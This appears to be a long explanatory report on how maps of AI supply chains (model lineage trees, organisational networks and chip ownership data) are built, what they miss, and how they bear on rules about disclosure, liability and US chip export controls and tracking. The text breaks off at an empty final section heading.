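# How AI supply chain maps can inform rules on computing power, disclosure, safety and liability

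## What is an AI supply chain, and what does a map of it record?

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components that produce an AI product. The components include computer chips, cloud services (computing power that companies rent out over the internet), datasets, models and the applications that the public sees. Few companies make all of these. One firm designs chips, another rents them out, another uses them to train a model, and another adapts that model for lawyers or doctors. A supply chain map records which organisations and components in this network depend on which others.

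AI supply chains are fairly recent. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes early machine learning as work that a single organisation, often a single researcher, did from end to end. Some of the earliest outsourcing was of data, as researchers began using free collections of labelled images and text instead of assembling their own. Meanwhile, researchers developed methods for adapting someone else's trained model to a new task. Outsourcing accelerated after 2022 with general-purpose models (many researchers call them foundation models) such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which other firms use to build products. Hopkins and colleagues regard this division of labour as a sign of a maturing industry, since it cuts costs and lets firms specialise. It also means that when a product fails or a government wants to regulate it, someone first has to find out who contributed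 what.

### One product, drawn as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the idea with an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. The version described here adds the hardware. Company A trains a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing a great deal of it. Company B fine-tunes that model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case patient records from two unrelated hospitals, C and D. B runs the fine-tuned model on chips rented from a cloud company and sells the product to clinics. A is the developer, B is a modifier (a firm that changes another's model), and a clinic that uses the product on its own authority is a deployer. "Upstream" means nearer to the source of an input, and "downstream" means nearer to the final user. Both terms are relative, so B is downstream of A and upstream of the clinic.

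A directed graph can represent this supply chain as a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. Hopkins and colleagues write the graph as G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. Each node is a component, and an edge (u, v) means that component u is used directly to make component v. A's language model, C's records and D's records each have an edge pointing to B's transcription model, so they are its parents. Its ancestors are all the components from which a path of arrows, of any length, leads to it. If A trained its language model on a collection of web text, that collection is an ancestor of B's model but not a parent, and B's model is a descendant of the collection.

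The rented chips need a node too, although Hopkins and colleagues include only models and datasets in their own graphs. The edge from the chips means something different from the other edges. B's model cannot run without the chips, but it inherits no flaws or private data from them the way it may from the hospital records.

A cycle is a path that leads back to where it started. Suppose A's contract lets it collect the notes that B's product writes and train its language model on them. A's model then depends partly on text from a product built on that model, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that such cycles can make text more uniform. Whether a map shows the cycle depends on its level of detail. If each version of A's model has its own node, every arrow runs forward in time and the map contains no cycle.

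The vocabulary is useful when a firm knows only part of its own graph. Suppose hospital C had added a public set of sample clinical notes to its records, and A had trained on the same notes. B knows little beyond its parents, so it believes that it has two separate sources and has no reason to check for overlap. Its model may then be overconfident about the material that came through both. Hopkins and colleagues call such links "hidden interactions". By their definition, if a firm knows its ancestors up to m steps away, the hidden interactions are the ones among ancestors further away.

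### Three kinds of map

A lineage map records which earlier models and datasets a given model descends from. Most of the data for these maps comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models there and linked them into family trees. One tree, which begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the other thirteen are quantizations, which are copies that store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children. The site has grown considerably since that study, and *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reports 2,556,240 model records as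 of 3 February 2026.

The name "family tree" is slightly misleading. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) strictly defines a tree as having one root (a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned) and exactly one parent for every other model. Merged models don't fit this definition because they have more than one parent. An Nvidia model in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, for instance, has one predecessor from Google and another from the Qwen family. Such a tree also records only models. For the transcription product, it would show a single arrow from A's model to B's and omit the hospitals. A regulator could use it to find every product that descends from a model with a known flaw, but it wouldn't help a patient of hospital C find out where their record went.

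An organisational map has companies, universities and public bodies as its nodes. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have published a large dataset of the ties between such organisations. Their paper, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, draws edges for supply, investment and ownership, and also for partnerships and competition, which run in both directions. Such a map suits questions about power and fragility. For example, two rival transcription firms might fine-tune language models that share no lineage but rent from the same cloud company. An outage or price rise there would affect both firms, and if neither could easily move elsewhere, the cloud company would be a chokepoint.

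Cycles on an organisational map often involve money, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Cen and colleagues note that some cycles are a sign of a healthy industry while others may inflate market values, and that no company in a cycle is clearly upstream of the others. Organisational maps also lack detail. An edge from A to B records that A supplies B, but not which version of A's model B's product uses.

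A map of chips can record who owns a chip or who uses it, and these may be different companies. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It puts the share of computing capacity held by five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71% at the end of 2025. The dataset counts rented chips under the cloud company, not the developer renting them, so B would not appear in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five large developers. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, but the median estimate is that in December 2025 it was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million.

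Neither dataset gives the chips' location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a separate database that uses customs and production data to estimate how chips are distributed between countries. Even a chip's location does not settle whose law applies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, argues that a government may be able to exercise authority over a foreign data centre through the company that operates it, if that company is from the government's own country. A regulator would thus need to find out at least four things about the chips behind B's product: who owns them, who uses them, where they are and which country the operator belongs to.

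### Why responsibility scatters

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in computer systems, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that the problem has since changed because the contributors now belong to different organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part and sells access to it as a service.

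They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see its own supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but it often knows nothing beyond that. In the transcription example, B knows A, the two hospitals and the cloud company, and perhaps which cloud company A uses. It probably does not know who labelled A's training data. A may not know that clinics are using its model to write medical notes.

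This matters for any law that asks firms to assess risks. A proper assessment requires knowing how a system was made and how people use it, and Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases no single firm knows enough about both. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for AI supply chains. That seems too strong. Their argument is conceptual and concerns firms under the contracts of the time, and they list ways for firms to learn more about the rest of the chain, such as tracking data as it moves between firms and making AI companies identify their customers. If rules can get the missing information to whoever must assess the risks, much of the objection no longer applies.

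Some of the hidden information is quite ordinary, such as system prompts, the standing instructions that a company attaches to every request a user makes of a language model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but see only that one, though all the prompts together shape what the model does. B could test its product carefully and still not know about an instruction from A that changes how the model describes patients.

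There is also information that nobody holds. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes risks that a supplier knows about but does not pass on, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, from risks that arise only when several firms' technologies interact. A duty to disclose can deal with the first kind, but the second requires someone to test the finished combination. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that working backwards from a bad output is hard in principle, because different inputs can lead a model to the same result. The chain itself may also change from one request to the next, as Cobbe and colleagues observe, because the output of one service can determine which service receives the data next. Relations between pairs of firms are steadier, so a map built from contracts records those relations but may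 miss the route that a particular patient's data took.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found that even engineers who readily acknowledge harms tend to place the duty to deal with them elsewhere in the chain. They interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. One, working far upstream, compared the job to making pipe machinery for a customer who then produces gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who assembled translation demos from ready-made parts, put the final responsibility on the client who deploys the service. A technical lead who worked much nearer to the users, at a firm with defence clients, was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the clients.

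Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the long-standing practice of splitting software into self-contained parts so that people working on one part can ignore the insides of the rest. Modularity is often sensible engineering, but as a habit of mind it leaves engineers feeling responsible only for their own module. The interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, because the sample is small and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. Not every participant shared it, and one wanted to be told where the software ended up and for what purpose. Still, the study suggests a limit to what mapping can do alone. A map may show engineers more of the supply chain without persuading them that they ought to act on what they see, so someone has to assign them that duty.

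### The policy case for mapping

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions that bear on regulation, gives the standard argument for mapping. Policymakers who know the main actors and processes at each stage can intervene at the most suitable point. Following the flow of chips can help authorities combat smuggling, which matters because American limits on chip exports to Russia and China have been hard to enforce. Courts can also assess liability and copyright infringement more precisely if they can trace components and design choices to the firms that made them, since infringement may occur in collecting data, training a model or generating an output.

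The smuggling argument has the most concrete evidence. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found cases of diverted Nvidia chips in six months of government records and believes that they understate the true volume. It also describes Megaspeed International, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, which imported $4.6 billion of it from 2022 to 2025 and has a complicated ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tracing those chips takes both a chip map, which shows where they landed, and an organisational map, which shows who owns the importer.

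A judge deciding who pays for a wrong dose in a transcript needs a detailed record of one supply chain, including versions and dates. A map of the whole industry would mainly help identify whom to ask. Reuel and colleagues pose how to create an auditable log of every actor's contribution as a research question, so the tool courts would most want did not yet exist when they wrote. Cen and colleagues call mapping "a necessary step to improving accountability". That is probably true of most rules but not all, since a law could make the seller liable for everything. The seller would then want the map to help recover the money from its suppliers.

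The case for disclosure is more modest, and so easier to accept. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Brown (2023) argues that organisations which deploy AI often need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them. One example is a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays and contains another company's voice recognition model. Three British regulators have an interest in the tool, covering medical safety, personal data and the quality of care. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, likewise asks developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to tell developers about refinements and actual effects. Disclosure rules can achieve much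 using only the direct links between neighbours in the chain, though other types of rule need longer or more detailed links.

| Type of rule | Links it must know | In the transcription example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | From chip seller to owner, location, operator and actual user | Who owns the rented chips, where they stand, who operates them, and that B is using them |
| Disclosure | From a model to the models and data behind it, and between neighbouring firms in both directions | A's model and the records from C and D; A's intended uses; error reports from clinics |
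| Safety | From developer through modifier to deployer | What A tested, what B changed, and how clinics use the product |
| Liability | From a particular harm back to a component, its maker and the contracts between the firms | Which version of A's model and which of B's changes lay behind a wrong note, and who had promised what to whom |

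## How are these maps built, and what do they miss?

Researchers build supply chain maps from what companies and developers make public. Some collect news stories and press releases automatically, some read announcements and enter the facts by hand, and some rely on the labels that developers attach to models on Hugging Face. The method largely determines what a map leaves out. The largest organisational map, by Cen and colleagues, uses automatic collection.

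### From web searches to a graph

Cen and colleagues start with 36 "seed" organisations that they class as major model providers, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral AI. They chose model providers because they think general-purpose models allowed so many other firms to enter the industry. For each seed, a program searches Google for the organisation's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". It runs a separate search for every month since November 2022, because a single search over four years would mostly return popular and recent pages. It also repeats each search within the news sites TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. This gives at most 60 results per seed per month.

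The program downloads the pages it can open. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then reads each page twice and lists the pairs of organisations it connects. Each pair becomes a row in a table, with a one-sentence description, an excerpt as evidence, and labels for the type, direction and status of the relationship. One row records Nvidia as a chip supplier to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Its evidence is a December 2025 article about ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026. The status is "proposed" because the plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell its H200 chips in China.

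The extraction produced about 314,000 rows, and Cen and colleagues discard two thirds of them. They remove rows that have no date, have nothing to do with AI or involve individual people, as well as rows about relationships that have ended, competition and public statements. The remaining 100,000 or so contain 15,406 different names. Many are variants of one another, and merging them (DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all become Google) leaves 9,699 organisations. Finally, they drop any organisation that appears in fewer than three rows, which leaves 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges.

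Each edge in this graph represents one type of relationship between two organisations in one month. If articles describe Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI in March and again in April, the graph gains two edges. Articles reported an investment relationship between the two in all 48 months of the period, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39, so this pair alone accounts for at least 134 edges.

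Dropping rarely mentioned names removes many errors, but it also removes more than half of the organisations. Small firms are the most likely to be removed, and Company B, the transcription software seller in the earlier example, would probably be among them. The public dataset is unfiltered, so users who care about small firms can include them.

### Which organisations come out on top

Cen and colleagues rank organisations by several measures of centrality, each reflecting a different kind of importance in a network. Google has the highest degree, or number of links, at 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also leads on betweenness, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives more credit for links to highly ranked organisations. Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps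 downstream, at 1,817.

All fifteen organisations in the published degree ranking were among the 36 seeds. Every search contained a seed's name, so the program looked for the seeds' relationships month after month and found those of other companies only when they came up in the same documents. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of seeds skews the rankings. The ranking may be a fair comparison of Google with Anthropic, but a regulator can't use it to identify the most important companies in AI, because a company outside the seed list might belong above both. A useful test would be to rerun the searches with chipmakers or medical software firms as seeds, which the program makes easy.

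The SpringRank measure partly avoids this problem. It treats every supply relationship as a spring that pulls the supplier towards a position one level above its customer, then finds the arrangement that strains the springs least. The organisations it places furthest upstream are TSMC, Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, all suppliers of chips or infrastructure and none of which is a seed. Buyers such as American federal agencies and Uber are at the other end. The ranking is more useful for finding suppliers that get few headlines, but it is a poor guide to power. It puts TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, near GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing capacity that customers can also get elsewhere.

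Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by using an algorithm to sort the network into clusters of closely linked organisations, then counting each organisation's neighbours outside its own cluster. Among companies that deal in chips and computing power, Nvidia has the most such neighbours, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. Trouble at a company with links to many clusters could spread widely. But a chokepoint is also a supplier that its customers cannot easily replace, and the dataset has no information about substitutes.

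### What the concentration figures measure

For concentration, Cen and colleagues look only at established relationships between companies. The top tenth of companies, about 370 of 3,677, hold about 80% of the ties. They also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. If s₁ is the first company's share of all ties, s₂ the second's and so on, the index is

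H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

where N is the number of companies. If all N companies have equal shares, H equals 1/N, so 1/H can be read as a number of equal firms. Suppose four firms hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the ties. Then H is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/H is about 1.9. The ties are about as concentrated as if two equal firms held them all.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal firms (1/H) |
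|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83.1 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |

Computing power and hardware is the most concentrated part of the supply chain by either measure. It includes 740 companies, but its ties are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly among about 18. The gap between hardware and models is less clear relative to the number of companies involved. The equivalent number of equal firms is 18.4 out of 740 (2.5%) for hardware and 27.6 out of 1,204 (2.3%) for models.

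The seeds affect these figures too. Nvidia is a seed, while TSMC, AMD, Intel and Broadcom are not, so part of Nvidia's lead in hardware may come from the search. Cen and colleagues treat the figure of 27.6 for models, which is below the 36 seeds, as a sign of good coverage, but I would draw the opposite conclusion.

The low figure is weak evidence of coverage, because a search built around 36 names would concentrate ties on those names even if it covered the rest of the industry poorly.

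Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share has grown since the end of 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all companies equal) to 1 (one company has everything). But 1/H has also risen, which indicates less concentration. The most likely explanation is that many companies with only one or two ties have joined the network, which raises the first two measures even if the leaders' own shares do not grow.

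A share of ties is different from a share of a market, because a multibillion-dollar chip order and a small pilot project each count as one tie if each makes the news in a single month. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect shares of revenue to show higher concentration. Epoch AI's estimate that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity is closer to what a competition authority would want, because it weights companies by how much capacity they own.

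Link counts are no better as a measure of dependence. In the semiconductor part of the dataset, Nvidia has 238 links, AMD 69, Intel 55 and TSMC 52. Yet TSMC manufactures the leading chips of both Nvidia and AMD, and a long stoppage at its factories would hurt them far more than losing almost any partner named in their press releases. A company's dependence on a supplier is determined by how much of an input the supplier provides and how long it would take to find a replacement, and news stories rarely report either.

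### How far to trust the recorded ties

To check the extraction, Cen and colleagues drew 50 relationships at random and compared five fields in each with its source: the article's title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. All five were right in 45 cases. They could not check four others because two pages had disappeared, one had changed and one was in Russian. The remaining row marked an investment as proposed when the article described a completed funding round.

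One error in 46 checkable rows is a good result, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about one in nine. The check also left out the direction field, which determines which company is upstream. It tested only whether a row matches its source document, and a row can match without describing a supply chain in any useful sense. For example, one of the dataset's data-supply ties runs from Google to Inflection AI, based on a privacy policy that covers users who log in through a Google account. Another runs from Meta to TechCrunch because Meta answered a reporter's questions about its training data.

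About 80% of the monthly ties come from a single document, 12% from two and 8% from three or more. A single document can be enough if it is a signed announcement, and several documents may still conflict. In February 2026, 31 documents covered Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and another reported that Nvidia was close to investing roughly $20 billion, but either report would put a tie between the two companies in the graph.

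Missing ties are a bigger problem, and checking a sample of recorded ties does not show how many are missing. Estimating that number would require comparing the map with an independent list, such as one company's full record of its suppliers. Some gaps arise because the searches and most of the sources are in English, Google ran the searches as if from San Francisco, and the program cannot read pages behind paywalls. The three news sites that the program searches by name supply about 45% of the extracted relationships. Cen and colleagues also chose not to use commercial databases such as PitchBook, so that anyone could check their results.

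Private deals are missing from the maps. In a May 2025 talk about the project, Sarah Cen said that confidentiality clauses hide many relationships between companies, and that a company's press release may describe a relationship differently from its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her team used only public sources, partly to find out what outsiders cannot learn and therefore where a disclosure rule is needed. This approach is sensible, but it works better for relationships that people already suspect than for those unknown outside the two companies.

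### Maps made by hand

An older project dealt with missing information more explicitly. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) recorded 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. The project had grown to 568 items from 117 organisations by the time of a second paper, by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2024). The map's nodes are products, so it can record that the image generator Stable Diffusion depends on LAION-5B, a large dataset of images from the web. The maintainers read new research papers every day and followed developers' blogs and social media. Every entry needed a public source and a maintainer's approval.

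When Bommasani and colleagues could not find a fact, they recorded "unknown" if it must exist but was unpublished, such as the emissions from training a model. They recorded "none" if they had looked for something that might not exist, such as a model's documentation. Counting the unknowns gives a rough measure of secrecy. The researchers use the term "dark matter" for things that must exist but about which no information is public, such as the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4. The newer dataset does not mark such gaps, so when two companies have no edge between them, a user cannot tell whether they have no relationship or a secret one.

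The maintainers curated the graph by hand and could not keep up with the industry. In a single week of May 2024, developers released more than 50 items that qualified for the graph, and Hugging Face already held over 150,000 models. The maintainers therefore selected what seemed prominent or influential. They also merged closely related versions. For example, all sizes of Meta's Llama 3 share one node.

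### Maps made from developers' own labels

Hugging Face lets developers tag a new model with the name of the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags for 1.86 million models, which gave them far more detail about versions than either of the other maps. They counted 191,072 links in which one model is a fine-tuned version of another, but only 40,922 chains of two such links. Most fine-tuning therefore seems to stop after one step, although a few families run to nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights models by downloads instead, and attributes 7% of downloads to models that have gone through two or more rounds of adaptation. Weighting by downloads is more useful to a regulator who cares about use, since many models on the site have hardly any users.

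The study's findings on licences and documentation matter more for regulation. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that the child had a different licence, usually a looser one, in 15% of them. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the terms. When a derived model's licence differs from Gemma's, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. A company that reads only the licence listed for the model it downloads could believe it has permissions the original developer never gave.

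Documentation also gets shorter as models are derived from other models. About 67% of the models have a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's uses, performance and risks. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. Safety information may therefore be scarcest for the models closest to users.

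These trees include only the links that developers chose to record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 1.92 million models on the site, 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% name a training dataset. The base model figure is hard to interpret because some models have no parent, but the dataset figure clearly shows a gap, since every trained model has training data.

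The links that do exist need checking. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that people often fill in the parent field by hand, or software exports it with a reference that matches no public model, so it treats each entry as a candidate until it is matched to a real model. Filling in missing fields can also be a mistake. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), which generates machine-readable lists of models' components, leaves them empty because the gaps are part of what it measures.

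Jewitt and colleagues extend the map to applications. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of Hugging Face models and kept only programs whose code loads one. After they removed incomplete chains and projects that nobody had marked as a favourite, they had 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Among applications built on models that came with their full licence text and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. The method works only for public code, so it would miss most commercial products.

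### Which map is good enough for which job?

Choosing whom to regulate requires the least from a map, provided that the map is only used to list candidates. A regulator can check each name before acting, so a few wrong entries do little harm. The dataset of Cen and colleagues is good enough for this, especially if the regulator looks at SpringRank as well as degree and adds chipmakers to the seeds. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did something similar in 2023, when it used *Ecosystem Graphs* instead of building its own database. It reported that 42% of the tracked models had openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The tracked models were a hand-picked set of prominent ones, which is fine for a first look at a market. A regulator would need to get figures on sales, capacity and the cost of switching from the companies themselves before imposing duties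 on a company because others depend on it.

A warning has to reach the firms that use a faulty component. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with the car industry, where American regulators can trace a defect to a shared part and have recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. They ask how the developers of Stable Diffusion, let alone the companies that had built products on it, would find out if LAION-5B turned out to contain illegal images. For openly available models, the Hugging Face trees are the best of the three maps for this. Anyone can follow the tags down from a faulty model and contact the owners of its descendants. This would miss many of them, but an incomplete list is still worth using because an unnecessary warning does little harm.

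None of these maps is adequate for models that developers sell as an online service. If company A offers its language model only this way, a customer, B, appears on a public map only if someone has written about the arrangement, and even then the map will not show which version B uses. A has B's account details and can contact B directly. The practical rule in such cases is to require the developer to warn its customers, and those customers to warn theirs.

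In court, these maps can only help a lawyer find evidence. Cen and colleagues advise users to check any critical edge against its source. If that source is a news story about a contract, a judge would want to see the contract itself. A parent tag on Hugging Face is somewhat stronger evidence, because it is usually the developer's own statement about its model. If the developer disputes the tag, statistical tests of whether one model derives from another may help. A missing edge proves almost nothing. About 93% of models on Hugging Face list no dataset, so a company accused of training on a stolen dataset cannot defend itself by pointing out that its model doesn't list it.

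## Which rules on computing power depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them?

Public maps rarely show where a particular chip ends up. Rules on computing power therefore depend on other records, such as orders, customs declarations, inspection reports and cloud accounts. To keep chips out of a country, a government has to know where sellers ship them. To stop companies from that country renting the same chips abroad, it also has to know who the large customers of foreign data centres are, and who owns those customers.

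Suppose Nvidia designs a chip that ends up in Malaysia. TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. A server maker builds it into a machine, and a reseller sells the machine to a data centre, whose operator rents it over the internet to a company that trains models. American export law can apply at each of these steps, even between two foreign companies, because it covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

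### The foundry and its customers

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It knows who placed an order, but may not know who the customer is acting for or how the chip will be used. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with a rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule requires a foundry to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data centre chips unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise.

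The foundry needs to know one link in the supply chain, the chip's designer, and who owns that designer. This is harder to establish for a new design firm with unclear owners than for a familiar customer like Nvidia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a second rule from November 2026, explains that designers without official approval now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

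Few companies work at this end of the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the chain's layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, in the version regulators use, which is based on market shares and gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. Cen and colleagues calculated their index from counts of ties instead.

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips (lithography) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
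| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

American agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. In packaging, one firm does close to 90% of the work, which alone adds about 8,100 (90 squared) to the score.

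Akimitsu argues that the danger of a chokepoint is lost supply, not a higher price. If only one firm makes an input that accounts for 1% of a server's cost, doubling the input's price adds 1% to that cost, but losing the input stops production. The lack of other suppliers also makes chokepoints attractive places for governments to intervene, because they need to watch only a handful of firms, provided that they have authority over them. ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines, is Dutch, so the United States needs cooperation from its allies. The annual American defence bill includes the MATCH Act, which would push those allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

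### From the factory to the data centre

Once the chip is on its way to a buyer, the main control is the export licence. Officials need to know where the chip is going, who will receive it and who owns the recipient.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls.

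One of these rules affects the chip in the example. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion (chips going on to a forbidden destination or user) higher than normal. The requirement does not apply if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia and a Malaysian company's data centre next door therefore fall under different rules, and a seller who knows only the delivery address cannot tell which apply.

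US policy on chip exports to China has alternated between loosening and tightening. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licence applications. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that, as of early December, officials still allowed Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case. The defence bill would ban exports of the newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

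Nobody knows how many chips reach China despite export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) uses public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, whereas the top of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's computing capacity is less than twice the bottom. Smuggling is harder to estimate because smugglers, unlike lawful companies, don't announce their data centres or publish accounts. Individual cases, like those that C4ADS found, give at best a minimum. The evidence seems strong enough to justify better tracking, but it is too weak to show whether the controls stop most of the chips they aim at.

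### Where the chip is now

A licence records where a chip was supposed to go. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check that it has not gone elsewhere. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The bill's definition of the term, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The department would choose between options such as periodic audits at the approved destination and signals from the chip itself.

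The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away, the distance light covers in 5 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometres. Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area, though probably not to a particular building.

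In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster supports the bill, and his account concerns only one company's chips. Still, Nvidia designs most AI chips, so its ability to comply matters more than any other company's.

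Rehman objects that "periodic" audits might follow a schedule, which would let data centres prepare for them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, wants random or short-notice inspections like those for nuclear material. The criticism seems right, but the Commerce Department could address much of it when it writes the detailed requirements, since the quoted definition doesn't rule out short notice.

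The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill would add new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the package. The House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirement has a good chance of becoming law, but it was still a proposal on 8 December.

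Even perfect location tracking would leave a large gap, because it would not show who uses a chip. The chip in the Malaysian data centre could report its location accurately every hour while a Chinese company used it from Beijing.

### Who rents the chip

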